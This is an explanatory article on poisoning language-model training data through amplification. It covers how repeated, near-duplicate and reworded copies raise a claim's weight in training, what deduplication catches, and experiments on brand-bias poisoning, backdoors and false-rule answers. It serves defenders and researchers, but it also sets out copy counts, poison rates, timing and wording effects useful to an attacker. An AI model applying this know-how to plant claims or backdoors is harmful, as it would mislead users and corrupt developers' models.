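# Data poisoning through repeated and redundant text

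## Repeated text as a form of data poisoning

Data poisoning means placing text in a language model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. Anyone who can publish on the web can do this through amplification, which means repeatedly posting one passage, or one claim in many wordings, so that it influences the model more than it should. Amplification doesn't require secret code words or access to the developer's systems. It is hard to defend against because training data already contains a lot of repetition, most of it accidental and some of it added on purpose by developers.

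### How a model learns from text

A language model reads text as tokens, each usually a word or part of one. It uses its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, to compute a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model processes a huge body of text (the corpus) in batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant through example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

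The relative amounts of text used at each stage of training matter for poisoning. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Olmo 3 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text and up to 100 billion more to improve its handling of long documents, all before post-training. No team can read 5.9 trillion tokens, and about three quarters of these came from ordinary web pages. Post-training uses far less text, of higher quality, but attackers can still reach it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that developers may gather human feedback from many participants.

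### From web pages to a corpus

A web corpus starts with crawling, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it reaches. Ettinger and colleagues began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages. Text extraction then separated the readable text from the page code. Their filters dropped blocklisted sites, documents of extreme length, text in languages other than English, common spam phrases and documents with a lot of internal repetition. The filters cut the collection from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

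Deduplication (finding copies and removing or down-weighting them) first removed exact copies, which made up 67% of what had passed the filters. Two further passes dealt with near-copies, which share most of their wording, and with long passages that recur in otherwise different documents. After these, 9.7 billion documents remained. The duplication came from repeated crawls of the same site, pages copied from one domain to another, and boilerplate.

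The last step, mixing, puts some repetition back. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web documents into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, set how much of each topic the model should see, and let the best documents appear up to seven times. In one published example, the worst 40% of documents are removed and the top 5% appear seven times each. If a planted page gets past deduplication as a single copy and the quality classifier rates it highly, mixing would repeat it along with the good text.

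### What a copy weighs

Pretraining minimises a quantity called the loss, which is large when the model gives low probability to the text in the corpus. He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, write the training objective as a sum over texts, each with its own multiplier. Under ordinary deduplication the multiplier is 1 for the copy that stays and 0 for the rest; under their own method it is a graded number, lower for text that is commoner in the corpus. If nobody deduplicates at all, the multiplier of each distinct text is simply its repeat count R, the number of times the model sees it:

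L(θ) = − Σ R(x) · log P(x | θ)

The sum runs over the distinct texts x, where θ is the model's weights and P(x | θ) is the probability that the model gives to x. A text with 100 copies contributes the same term 100 times, which is equivalent to including the text once and multiplying its term by 100. The text's contribution to the gradient, which sets the direction in which training moves the model's weights, scales in the same way.

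Suppose a corpus has ten equally long documents, each containing the words "the bridge opened in" followed by a year. Nine give 1913 and one gives 1931. Each document counts equally in the training loss, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies, so the best prediction is 1913 with 90% probability and 1931 with 10%. If someone reposts the 1931 document until 100 of the corpus's 109 documents are copies of it, the best prediction gives 1931 about 92%, even though the copies add no new evidence about the bridge. Removing the added copies returns the figure to 10%.

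The equality holds for the formula, but it doesn't imply that 100 copies have 100 times the effect. Once a model predicts a text well, further copies leave little error to correct. The effect also depends on more than the total amount of repetition. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that kept repeated text at a tenth of all tokens and varied only R. The harm to the model changed with R and was worst at an intermediate value.

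A document's length also affects its influence on training, because the document's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If one of ten 100-token documents grows to 1,000 tokens, it makes up 1,000 of the corpus's 1,900 tokens, or 53%, even though it appears only once. This is a reason to measure an attacker's presence by the poison rate, the share of training tokens that the attacker supplied, as well as by the number of documents.

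### Accident, policy, attack and padding

The most extreme repetition in training data is accidental. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a widely used web corpus whose makers had already removed repeated paragraphs. Near-copies made up 3% of C4's documents, including one group of 250,933. They made up almost 14% of RealNews, a corpus of news articles, where the same story often runs on several sites. Much of the near-copied text in C4 looked computer-generated, identical except for a place, a product or a date, and nothing suggests that it was written with language models in mind.

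Developers also repeat text deliberately. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) describes a procedure that sets the number of copies of each document by its quality score. How well repetition works depends on the text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) kept the total share of high-quality text fixed but filled it with fewer distinct texts, each repeated more often. Repeated mathematics could largely replace new mathematics, while repeating Wikipedia text caused a modest loss at two passes and a substantially larger one beyond that. He et al. argue that repetition should be a deliberate choice. Defenders should therefore keep a record of which copies the developer intended. Without one, a text that appears seven times in the training mix could have been repeated for its high quality score or planted by an attacker.

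An outside attacker can exploit the same effect by repeating a claim. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who posts automated comments under other people's web pages, with no access to the developer's systems and no control over which pages a crawler will visit. The attacker can only raise the odds that a crawler collects the comments, and the obvious way to do that is to post more of them.

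Official advice does not quite have a category for amplification. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, lists unintended duplicates under one heading, as a cause of poor generalisation, and planted falsehoods under another. Amplification belongs under both. The guidance also recommends consensus as a test for web-crawled data. For example, a developer might trust an image caption only when it appears on many websites. This test works against a single hijacked page, but an attacker who can write to thousands of pages can fake the consensus. The guidance is right, though, that a wide campaign is harder to mount than a single edit.

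Padding is keywords, filler or restatement that lengthens a single document without adding information. Counting duplicate documents will miss it, since each padded page may be unique. Ettinger and colleagues used a separate rule for padding in their collection of academic PDFs, discarding any document in which spam or search-optimisation keywords exceeded 0.4% of the words. The technique predates language models. NIST describes an attack on email filters in which spam messages carried long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that filters trained on them began to block legitimate mail.

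### What an attacker might want

Graf and colleagues describe two broad aims an attacker may have. One is to reach the model's users by making the model produce a particular claim, narrative or recommendation, and the other is to damage the model itself.

Researchers tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make a model favour one brand over a rival. For each of three pairs of rivals, such as Citroen and Renault, they wrote 60 short passages favouring one side, planted 40 in the pretraining data and kept 20 for the test. A clean model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the favoured name 52.5% of the time, close to chance. Poisoning 0.001% of the data raised this to 63.7%, and poisoning 0.1% raised it to 71.5%. Post-training on clean data then removed most of the shift. The poisoned models fell to about 54%, against 51.3% for the clean one. The smallest model in the series kept roughly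 40% of its bias, a larger share than the others.

The experiment tested the effect of repeating passages as much as the effect of planting them. Forty passages of about forty words each come to roughly 2,000 tokens. The larger model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the lowest poison rate means around 520,000 planted tokens, with each passage appearing roughly 260 times. At the highest rate, each appears roughly 26,000 times.

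An attacker may also want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger phrase is present and so stays hidden in ordinary use. Anthropic and its partners needed only 250 documents to plant a simple one in models of up to 13 billion weights. An attacker may instead try to make the model worse overall, which NIST calls availability poisoning. The damage usually shows up in a developer's standard performance measurements, so this is the easiest of these aims to notice, though not necessarily to trace.

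### Weights and retrieval

Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and add the pages they find to the text the model reads. This process, called retrieval, leaves the model's weights unchanged. NIST distinguishes attacks on training from attacks on retrieval by what the attacker controls. "Training data control" means inserting or altering training samples, while "resource control" means altering documents or web pages that the model takes in when it is used. The copy-weighted loss applies only to training. Once a false page goes offline, retrieval can no longer fetch it, but a model that learned the page's claim in pretraining keeps it until further training changes the weights.

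Public reports often conflate poisoning of a chatbot's training data with poisoning of its search results, though the two need different remedies. In 2025 the misinformation tracker NewsGuard described a tactic of seeding false claims online so that they would enter either training data or the search indexes that chatbots use. The audit *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found that chatbots cited the Kremlin-linked Pravda network mostly on narrow questions for which credible pages were scarce, which suggests that the links came from search. Because a cited link is evidence only of what a chatbot retrieved, testers have to turn search off to find out what the model learned in training.

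OpenAI has separate crawler settings for training (GPTBot) and search (OAI-SearchBot), and site owners can block either. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so one planted page can affect the model's weights, appear in search results, or both.

### The order of a defender's work

The first thing to estimate is how many copies of a text it takes to change a model of a given size, because any threshold set without that estimate is a guess. The second is how much planted text would survive the particular corpus's crawl, extraction and filters. Text that has a large effect but almost never gets through may deserve less money than text that has a modest effect but gets through daily.

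The defender then removes copies, starting with exact ones because finding them takes little compute and, judging by Olmo 3, removing them can shrink the pool by two thirds before the more compute-intensive comparisons start. Filters against padding then target the redundancy that remains within single pages. Ettinger and colleagues checked for internal repetition before deduplication, but including both steps probably matters more than their order. Finally, the defender tests the trained model, with search switched off, for claims and preferences that the earlier steps let through. Fixing a problem found at this stage may require retraining from scratch.

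## What a given number of copies does to a model

The number of copies needed to change a model depends on the kind of change. In the experiments so far, a few dozen copies of a passage left a clear trace in a model with 8 billion weights. Making a model worse at language in general took far more, with repeated text making up several percent of its training data. Teaching a model a claim that it can apply to new questions depends on the wording of the copies as well as their number.

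### Memorisation and the repeat count

Memorisation is the easiest of these effects to measure, because a tester can compare a model's output with the corpus word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, against the Pile, the 825-gigabyte public corpus used to train them. They gave a model the text leading up to a passage and counted the passage as extractable if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Fifty tokens is about 25 words, longer than a typical English sentence. Because heavily repeated passages are rare and a random sample would have contained almost none, the team grouped passages by number of copies, from 2 to about 900, and drew 1,000 from each group.

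The share of extractable passages rose log-linearly with the number of copies, so going from 200 copies to 400 added about as many percentage points as going from 20 to 40. Models sometimes recited passages with only a few copies, but rarely. A model with ten times as many weights could recite a further 19% of the passages. To rule out good guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older family trained on a different corpus. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

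The result also depended on how much preceding text the tester supplied. The largest model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. If a defender's short prompt fails to reproduce a passage, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model has not memorised it.

Naturally occurring copies make it hard to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the text itself. Page templates and licence notices recur thousands of times, but they might be easy for a model to predict anyway. Researchers can address this by choosing at random which texts to repeat. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained pairs of models, with 1 or 8 billion weights, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. For one model in each pair, they added book passages, biographies, test questions and other short texts to the training data. They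 randomly assigned most of these texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and first removed 7,540 web documents that matched the insertions so that the counts would be right.

They then ran membership tests, which use the probabilities a model gives to a passage to judge whether it was trained on that passage. The table shows results for passages from little-read books in the largest model, which has 8 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens. Each score is the chance that the test ranks a random inserted passage above a random held-out one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

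| Copies in training | Score using the loss alone | Score using a more elaborate test, Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.813 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.949 |

These tests detected almost nothing after a single copy, but detection was nearly certain after 64. In other tests, fewer copies were enough. After 16 copies, the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens almost always filled in personal details from the inserted biographies when given enough of the surrounding text. On some sets of test questions, models began to remember the answers after one copy. Any claim about how many copies it takes should therefore name the test used.

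A copy count also needs to be reported with the size of the corpus. Wei and colleagues put the same insertions into both corpora, where they made up 0.08% of the smaller and 0.016% of the larger. At the same number of copies, the model trained on the larger corpus memorised less on nearly every task. The researchers conclude that memorisation depends on a text's frequency relative to the whole corpus. If it depended on that frequency alone, 64 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 320 in 500 billion, and to nearly 3,800 in the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3, but two corpus sizes are too few to establish that proportion. Developers with larger corpora also tend to train larger models, which has the opposite effect, since the 8-billion-weight models memorised text at lower counts than the 1-billion-weight ones. Dilution may also protect less against backdoors, which Anthropic and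 its partners planted with the same 250 documents in models of different sizes.

The timing of the copies also matters. In a further set of models with 1 billion weights, Wei and colleagues inserted the copies during only one part of training. The finished model hadn't retained copies that came only in the first quarter, but when they came only in the last quarter, it memorised more than when they were spread throughout training. The researchers conclude that developers should place sensitive text early. For poisoning, the result suggests scrutinising most closely the smaller, higher-quality sets of text added at the end of pretraining.

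### Harm to the model as a whole

The insertions in Hubble did no measurable damage to the models' general abilities, but larger amounts of repetition do. Hernandez and colleagues (2022) repeated a small part of the training data and found that models got worse at predicting text they had never seen. According to Wei and colleagues, the harm in those experiments became serious at about 3% of the data. It was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. Hernandez and colleagues expressed the harm as a loss of effective size, as though the model had fewer weights, and linked it to damage to induction heads, the parts of a network that continue patterns from earlier in a text. A weakness of their design is that they gave every model the same number of training tokens, which was too few for the large models and far more than the small ones needed.

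In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues repeated the experiment with training budgets that grew with the model. They trained six sizes of model, from 34 million to 344 million weights, on a deduplicated collection of educational web pages. The standard budget was 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of compute. In every run with repetition, the repeated tenth of the tokens came from a pool of documents that the model saw R times each. If T is the total number of training tokens, the size of the pool is:

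D = 0.1 × T / R

For the largest model, T is about 6.9 billion, so the repeated part is about 690 million tokens. That could be 69 million different tokens seen ten times each, or 690,000 seen a thousand times.

Loss on unseen text peaked at an intermediate number of repetitions, R, which was lower for larger models. The smallest model did worst with a pool of about 50,000 tokens repeated about 1,400 times, and the largest with about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times. Across the experiments, the worst setting raised the loss by 1.0% to 4.2%, with a median of 3.1%. Training for longer or shorter than the standard budget had little effect on where the peak occurred.

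A 3% rise in loss represents a lot of wasted compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. The researchers fitted a curve to their six standard-budget runs without repetition and used it to estimate how much compute a clean run would need to reach the same loss as a run with repetition. For the 344-million-weight model, the curve predicts a loss of about 2.93 with the full compute and about 3.01 with two thirds of it. The worst repetition setting left the model at roughly 3.01, so it in effect wasted 33% of the compute. The waste at the worst setting was 19% for the two smallest models and rose with model size. The exact percentages are less certain than the peak itself, because the curve has three free parameters and is fitted to only six points, and the team ran each setting only once.

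They also fitted a formula for the position of the peak, in which the worst R falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, it gives about seven copies. That number is not a reliable threshold, because the largest model in the experiment was 23 times smaller, and beyond roughly 60 billion weights the formula gives a meaningless result of fewer than one copy. The safer reading is that, as models grow, the most harmful repetition shifts from a tiny pool repeated very often towards a larger pool repeated less.

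A possible explanation for why the middle is worst comes from linear regression, a much simpler method that predicts an answer as a weighted sum of inputs. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same peak there. They hid some of the inputs, so that part of each answer looked like noise. Across fresh examples this noise varies and largely averages out. When one example appears r times, the identical noise comes back r times, and the model fits it as if it were a pattern. The variance this contributes grows with r², whereas the variance from r fresh examples grows only with r. At low r the copies carry too little weight to do much harm. At very high r, with the total fixed, the pool is so small that the model can fit it exactly without disturbing much else. The harm is greatest in between, where the pool is heavy enough to influence the model and too large to fit without disturbing the rest. Linear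 regression lacks most of what makes up a language model, so this is an explanation by analogy, but it does show that the peak can occur without anything specific to language models.

An outsider would struggle to do this sort of damage, because a tenth of Olmo 3's pretraining text is 590 billion tokens. Repetition on that scale would more likely come from failed deduplication, or from a developer's choice to repeat text, than from an attack.

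Repeating the whole corpus equally is much less harmful than repeating part of it. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* summarises the finding of Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) that up to about four passes over a whole corpus were nearly as good as the same quantity of new text. The copy-weighted loss helps to explain the difference. Four passes multiply every text's R by four, which keeps the proportions between texts the same, whereas repeating a tenth of the data changes them. Extra passes therefore leave the poison rate unchanged. Over four passes, the model sees a planted passage with 100 copies in the corpus 400 times, but it also sees everything else four times as often.

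Four passes may still be too many for some combinations of model and corpus. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million weights on documents drawn at random, with replacement, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. Small models seemed fine even with small pools, but the harm to larger models grew quickly. The larger models also trained for longer, which repeated each document more often, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. In practice, larger models do tend to train for longer, so a developer who tests a data mix on small models can miss a repetition problem that appears only in the full-sized run.

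### Near-copies count for part of a copy

Everything so far concerns exact copies, but much of the repetition on the web is inexact. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much a near-copy adds to a model's memory of the original. They generated 100-token passages and chose about half of them at random. They added each chosen passage, along with several altered versions of it, to the training data of an existing model and continued its pretraining. They then used a membership test to measure how well the model recognised the original wording, and found how many exact copies would have produced the same score. Dividing that number by the number of altered versions gives the value of each one, where 1 means as good as an exact copy and 0 means no effect.

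The team tested four models with between 1 and 3 billion weights. A near-copy with 10% of its tokens replaced was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy. The table gives the results for the GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion weights.

| Change to each 100-token copy | Worth, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.70 |
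| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 20 tokens replaced at random | 0.34 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Whole passage reworded by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Whole passage reworded by Mistral-7B | 0.21 |
| Whole passage reworded by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

Memory in these models depended much more on the wording than on the meaning. A passage garbled by replacing 20 tokens at random was worth as much as GPT-4o's fluent rewording. Plausible replacements preserved more of the meaning than random ones, but with 10 tokens changed they added only 0.11 to a copy's worth. Of the three rewording models, GPT-4o produced versions that shared the most four-token sequences with the original and Llama the fewest, and the worth of a copy fell in the same order. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that even the reworded copies worked mainly through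 the words they shared with the original. They don't rule out some memory for meaning, and they note that larger models trained from scratch might show more of it.

Word order mattered too. A copy in which a tenth of all token pairs were swapped counted for only about 0.53 of an exact copy. But even after heavy shuffling, the fragments added more to the model's memory than they would have if scattered separately through the corpus. The model can evidently piece a passage together from imperfect versions, hence the "mosaic" in the title.

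We can use these weights to correct a raw count of copies. Shilov and colleagues looked for near-copies in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They picked 100 passages that each had about 1,000 exact copies, scanned 5% of the corpus and scaled up the result. On average, each passage also had about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits of the original. Some came from Wikipedia articles on French communes, which share a template with the names changed. Each near-copy within that distance counts as at least 0.6 of an exact copy, so the 4,000 add the equivalent of at least 2,400 exact copies. A defender who counted only exact copies would find about 1,000, but the model would memorize the passage as if there were at least 3,400. The researchers chose these passages because they recur so often, and a typical passage would have far fewer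 near-copies.

### Reworded copies and larger models

Kazdan and colleagues studied the same question by comparing gradients. They translated each of 1,000 web documents into Chinese, French and German, and also made lightly corrupted versions with changes such as missing words, wrong characters or alternating capitals. They compared the gradient of each document with that of each altered version using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

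In weaker models, the gradients of a document and its altered version were sometimes no more similar than those of two unrelated English documents. A text's language and capitalization affected the gradient more than its meaning did. The gradients of these pairs aligned more closely in stronger models. Alignment also increased during training, and larger models reached a given level in fewer steps.

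This led the researchers to define duplication relative to a model. Two documents are *effective duplicates* for a model if the cosine similarity of their gradients is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance between 0 and 1. An English page and its German translation may be effective duplicates for a large model but not for a small one.

To work out what this does to a whole corpus, they split each document's gradient into three parts: an average that all documents share, a part that depends on the document's meaning, and a part that depends on its particular wording. After subtracting the average, they write ρ for the share of the remaining squared length that comes from meaning. Under their simplifying assumptions, ρ is also the typical similarity between two reworded copies. (It is a different quantity from the worth of a near-copy in the table above.) Suppose that a model trains on n documents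 that express K distinct meanings, all equally common. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent documents that would give an equally reliable average gradient, is:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

With 10,000 documents, 1,000 meanings and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 0.5 × 9,999/1,000, or just under 6, so the effective sample size is about 1,667. More documents on the same 1,000 meanings would add very little, because the formula levels off at K/ρ, here 2,000. For the same 10,000 documents, the effective sample size would be about 5,000 with ρ = 0.1 and about 1,000 with ρ = 0.9. These values of ρ are illustrative. But if ρ rises as models improve, as the gradient comparisons indicate, a fixed corpus contains less independent information for each new generation of models.

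Estimates based on small samples also understate how much reworded text a large corpus contains. Kazdan and colleagues converted about 190 million deduplicated web documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content near one another, and measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbour. In samples of up to about a million documents, the typical distance shrank along a predictable curve as the sample grew. Beyond about 10 million, it shrank much faster. In a corpus written entirely by language models, the faster shrinking began at about a tenth of that size.

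### Why copies add up

Copies with a low effective sample size contain little information, but an attacker can still use them to do harm, because pushing the model in one particular direction doesn't require giving it new information.

Imagine 100 texts, each of which would push the weights by one unit, and hold the weights fixed while adding up the pushes. If the texts are exact copies, every push points the same way and the total is 100. If the texts are unrelated, the pushes point in different directions and mostly cancel out, leaving a total of about √100, or 10. For reworded copies with a typical similarity of ρ, the expected squared length of the sum is:

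n + n(n − 1)ρ

With n = 100 and ρ = 0.5, this is 100 + 9,900 × 0.5 = 5,050, and the total push is its square root, about 71.

Nearly all of that 71 comes from the shared meaning. The meaning part of each push has a length of √0.5, or about 0.71, and always points the same way, so 100 of them add up to 71. The wording parts are just as long but point in unrelated directions, so 100 of them add up to only about 7. Rewording a text therefore does little to weaken the push towards the shared meaning, but largely cancels the push towards any particular phrasing.

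For 100 reworded copies of a single text, K is 1 and the effective sample size is 100 / (1 + 0.5 × 99), or about 2. Amplification works because the copies hold only about as much independent information as two texts but push the weights seven times as hard as 100 unrelated texts would.

The sum holds only while the weights are fixed. During training, later copies have less effect on the weights than earlier ones, and the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, rescales the gradients. The figures of 100, 71 and 10 are best read as the relative strength of the three kinds of text at one moment in training.

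This seems to conflict with the finding that a reworded copy was worth only 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact one, partly because the two teams measured different things. Shilov and colleagues tested whether a model recognised one specific wording, and a text's wording-specific effect on the weights is the part that cancels when copies differ. The gradient comparison covers all of a text's effects on the weights, including those that change how the model handles other texts on the same subject. The difference in models also matters, since memory for wording may dominate in a model with a billion weights and less so in a much larger one.

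The results from Kazdan and colleagues make it likely that reworded copies reinforce one another in large models, but they don't show how strongly, which leaves the effect on poisoning uncertain. The researchers compared translations and corrupted texts, not rewordings in the same language. They used exact copies in their training runs because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to respond to meaning.

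### Repeating a sentence and teaching a fact

A model that recognises a sentence may still be unable to use what it says. Wei and colleagues found that on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, models that had memorised some of the answers did worse on slightly altered versions of those questions than on questions they had never seen. When memorised questions appeared in a different format from the one in training, accuracy sometimes fell as the number of copies rose.

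Varied wording seems to help with this. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared two ways of teaching new facts to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights. One group trained repeatedly on the same sentence in two formats, while the other trained on restatements, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. The researchers marked the models' answers to new questions strictly and leniently. After training on the repeated sentence, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so the models often had roughly the right idea but couldn't give the right answer. With varied training, the gap was 3 to 4 points. The difference appeared on questions that asked the models to apply the fact, combine it with another, or reason about what would follow if it were different. However, the study gave finished models additional training,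 and pretraining might behave differently.

Earlier results from pretraining conflict. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that rewording helped models learn facts, while Chang and colleagues (2024) found that it made learning worse. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) suggests that batch size explains the difference. Allen-Zhu and Li trained on batches of 96 chunks of 512 tokens, or about 49,000 tokens per weight update. Chang and colleagues used 2,048 chunks of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million. In a batch 85 times as large, other text can outweigh the effect of the reworded passages. If this is right, varied wording should help less in large-scale pretraining, where batches are big, than in later training on smaller batches.

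The effect of reworded copies also depends on the size of the model. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* reports that exact repetition improved performance for about 20 exposures, after which performance levelled off and then dropped sharply as the model overfitted to the exact sentences. Mixing in reworded versions extended the improvement to about 40 exposures in models with 7 billion weights or more, but did slight harm at 1 billion. A defender who tested only a small model would wrongly conclude that reworded copies are no threat to a larger one.

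In its review of the field, *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes research in which models learned invented facts during pretraining through many small gains, each of which decayed unless the fact came up again. It also reports that models could answer questions about a fact after fine-tuning only if the fact had appeared in several phrasings during pretraining. Consistent with this, Wei and colleagues found that testers could still extract personal details from separate models trained on reworded biographies, and that the models retained those details across different wordings.

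An attacker can more reliably make a model reproduce a particular slogan or link with exact copies than with reworded ones. But in a large enough model, reworded copies may do more to teach a claim that the model can restate and reason from. A defender who checks only whether the model can complete a planted sentence could therefore miss that it has learned the claim, which is more useful to the attacker.

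## Why training counts copies as confirmation

As the bridge example in the first section showed, the loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus, so copies of a claim raise its probability just as independent reports do. But real models don't reach that optimum, and only experiments can show whether correct answers have another advantage that offsets the copies.

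### The lowest loss matches the counts

Suppose a corpus asks the same question 400 times, in the same context each time. The answer is false in 300 of the texts and correct in 100, and no other answer appears. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the false answer, so that the correct one gets 1 − p. The part of the loss that depends on p is:

L(p) = −300 log p − 100 log(1 − p)

The slope of the loss is −300/p + 100/(1 − p), which is zero when 100p = 300(1 − p), or p = 0.75. The slope is negative below that value and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at p = 0.75. In general, if the number of false texts is a and the number of correct ones is b, the loss is lowest at p = a/(a + b).

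A model that favours the correct answer has a higher loss on this corpus. Using natural logarithms, the average loss per text is 0.56 at p = 0.75. It would be 1.11 for a model that gave the correct answer a probability of 75%, and 3.46 for one that gave it 99%. Training on this corpus would push both models back towards the false answer.

The effect on users depends on how the model picks each token. If it samples in proportion to its probabilities, about three in four answers will be false. If it always picks the most probable token, every answer will be false. In that case, an attacker facing 100 correct texts needs only 101 false ones.

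The formula depends only on two counts, so it gives the same p whether 300 people each made the same mistake or one person wrote an article and reposted it 299 times, although these cases differ greatly as evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a standard result for combining reports whose errors follow a bell curve. The formula is the same as the previous section's effective sample size for texts that all share one meaning, but ρ is now the correlation between the errors of any two reports. Exact copies have ρ = 1, so 300 of them are worth one independent report. Even at ρ = 0.3, 300 reports are worth only about 3.3 independent ones. Someone who knew where the texts came from would therefore side with 100 independent correct reports at either value of ρ, but the training loss would still be lowest when the model assigns the false answer a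 probability of 75%.

The condition "in the same context" also matters. If all 300 false texts had the same site name above the question, a model would minimize its loss by giving the false answer after that name and the correct answer elsewhere. A model can therefore learn to answer differently depending on the source, but only if the surrounding words help distinguish one source from another. They help little when the copies are scattered across many unrelated sites.

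### Whether correct answers win anyway

Correct answers might still have an advantage, since they tend to be consistent with one another. A model that has learned arithmetic can work out a correct sum, but it has to memorise a random mistake. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random. In another, all the errors for each type of problem followed a single false rule, so the wrong answers were as regular as the right ones.

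The measure was the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false))

The sum includes every wrong solution the error-generating program could have produced for that problem. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50% when each problem has one correct and one wrong solution, and 20% when each problem has one correct and four wrong solutions. The table gives the results for models with 86 million weights.

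| Wrong solutions in the training data | Share expected from frequency alone | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| One random error per problem | 50% | 59.0% |
| One error per problem, from a consistent false rule | 50% | 48.8% |
| One error per problem, from a false rule that alters only the first multiplication | 50% | 55.6% |
| Four random errors per problem | 20% | 36.1% |

The correct solution gained nine percentage points over what frequency predicts when the errors were random, but it gained nothing at any size when they followed a consistent false rule. Its shares in the second case were between 43.5% and 48.8%, slightly short of 50% mostly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were 46.7% to 49.3%.

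The exception in the third row shows that consistency alone doesn't decide the outcome. That false rule was also consistent, but the correct solution beat it at every size. Krestnikov has no explanation backed by measurements, though it may matter that the rule left the rest of each worked solution correct.

The advantage over random errors is also less reliable in small models. On this corpus, the three smaller sizes assigned the correct solution less than half the probability, and the smallest, with 3.5 million weights, assigned it 18.6%. Part of that shortfall comes from the measure, because small models spread probability over wrong solutions that never occurred in training. Even a model of the smallest size trained on a related corpus with no false solutions assigned the correct one only 64.1%. On a second corpus, the advantage appeared in models with 12 million weights or more.

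Krestnikov's results look much weaker than those of earlier studies because such studies usually measure preference in a flawed way. They compare the correct answer with one wrong answer and count how often the correct one gets the higher probability. Suppose half the answers in the training data are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten errors. A model that only matched these frequencies would give 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each error. The correct answer would get the higher probability in every comparison, even though the errors together got half. The 86-million-weight model in the table's first row scored 87.4% on a pairwise test, but the correct answer's share of the probability was 59.0%. In an earlier version of Krestnikov's paper, which relied on pairwise tests, going from one false rule to two raised the score from 47% to 79%. On the new measure, the share barely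 changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

The same arithmetic makes amplification more dangerous than ordinary error. When people make different mistakes, the model divides the probability of a false answer among them, so the correct answer can still be the most probable, whereas copies of one mistake put all of that probability on a single answer. When 60% of the solutions followed the consistent false rule, Krestnikov's models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. Pairwise tests are valid here because each problem has only one false solution.

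The result held in larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights. The correct solutions' share was about 55% to 57% against random errors and 49% to 51% against a consistent false rule. It fell to between 43% and 45% when the false solution followed a pattern that the model could work out from one digit in the problem. The correct solution was still more probable than the particular false one used in training, so the drop may reflect lower overall confidence more than a shift towards the planted error.

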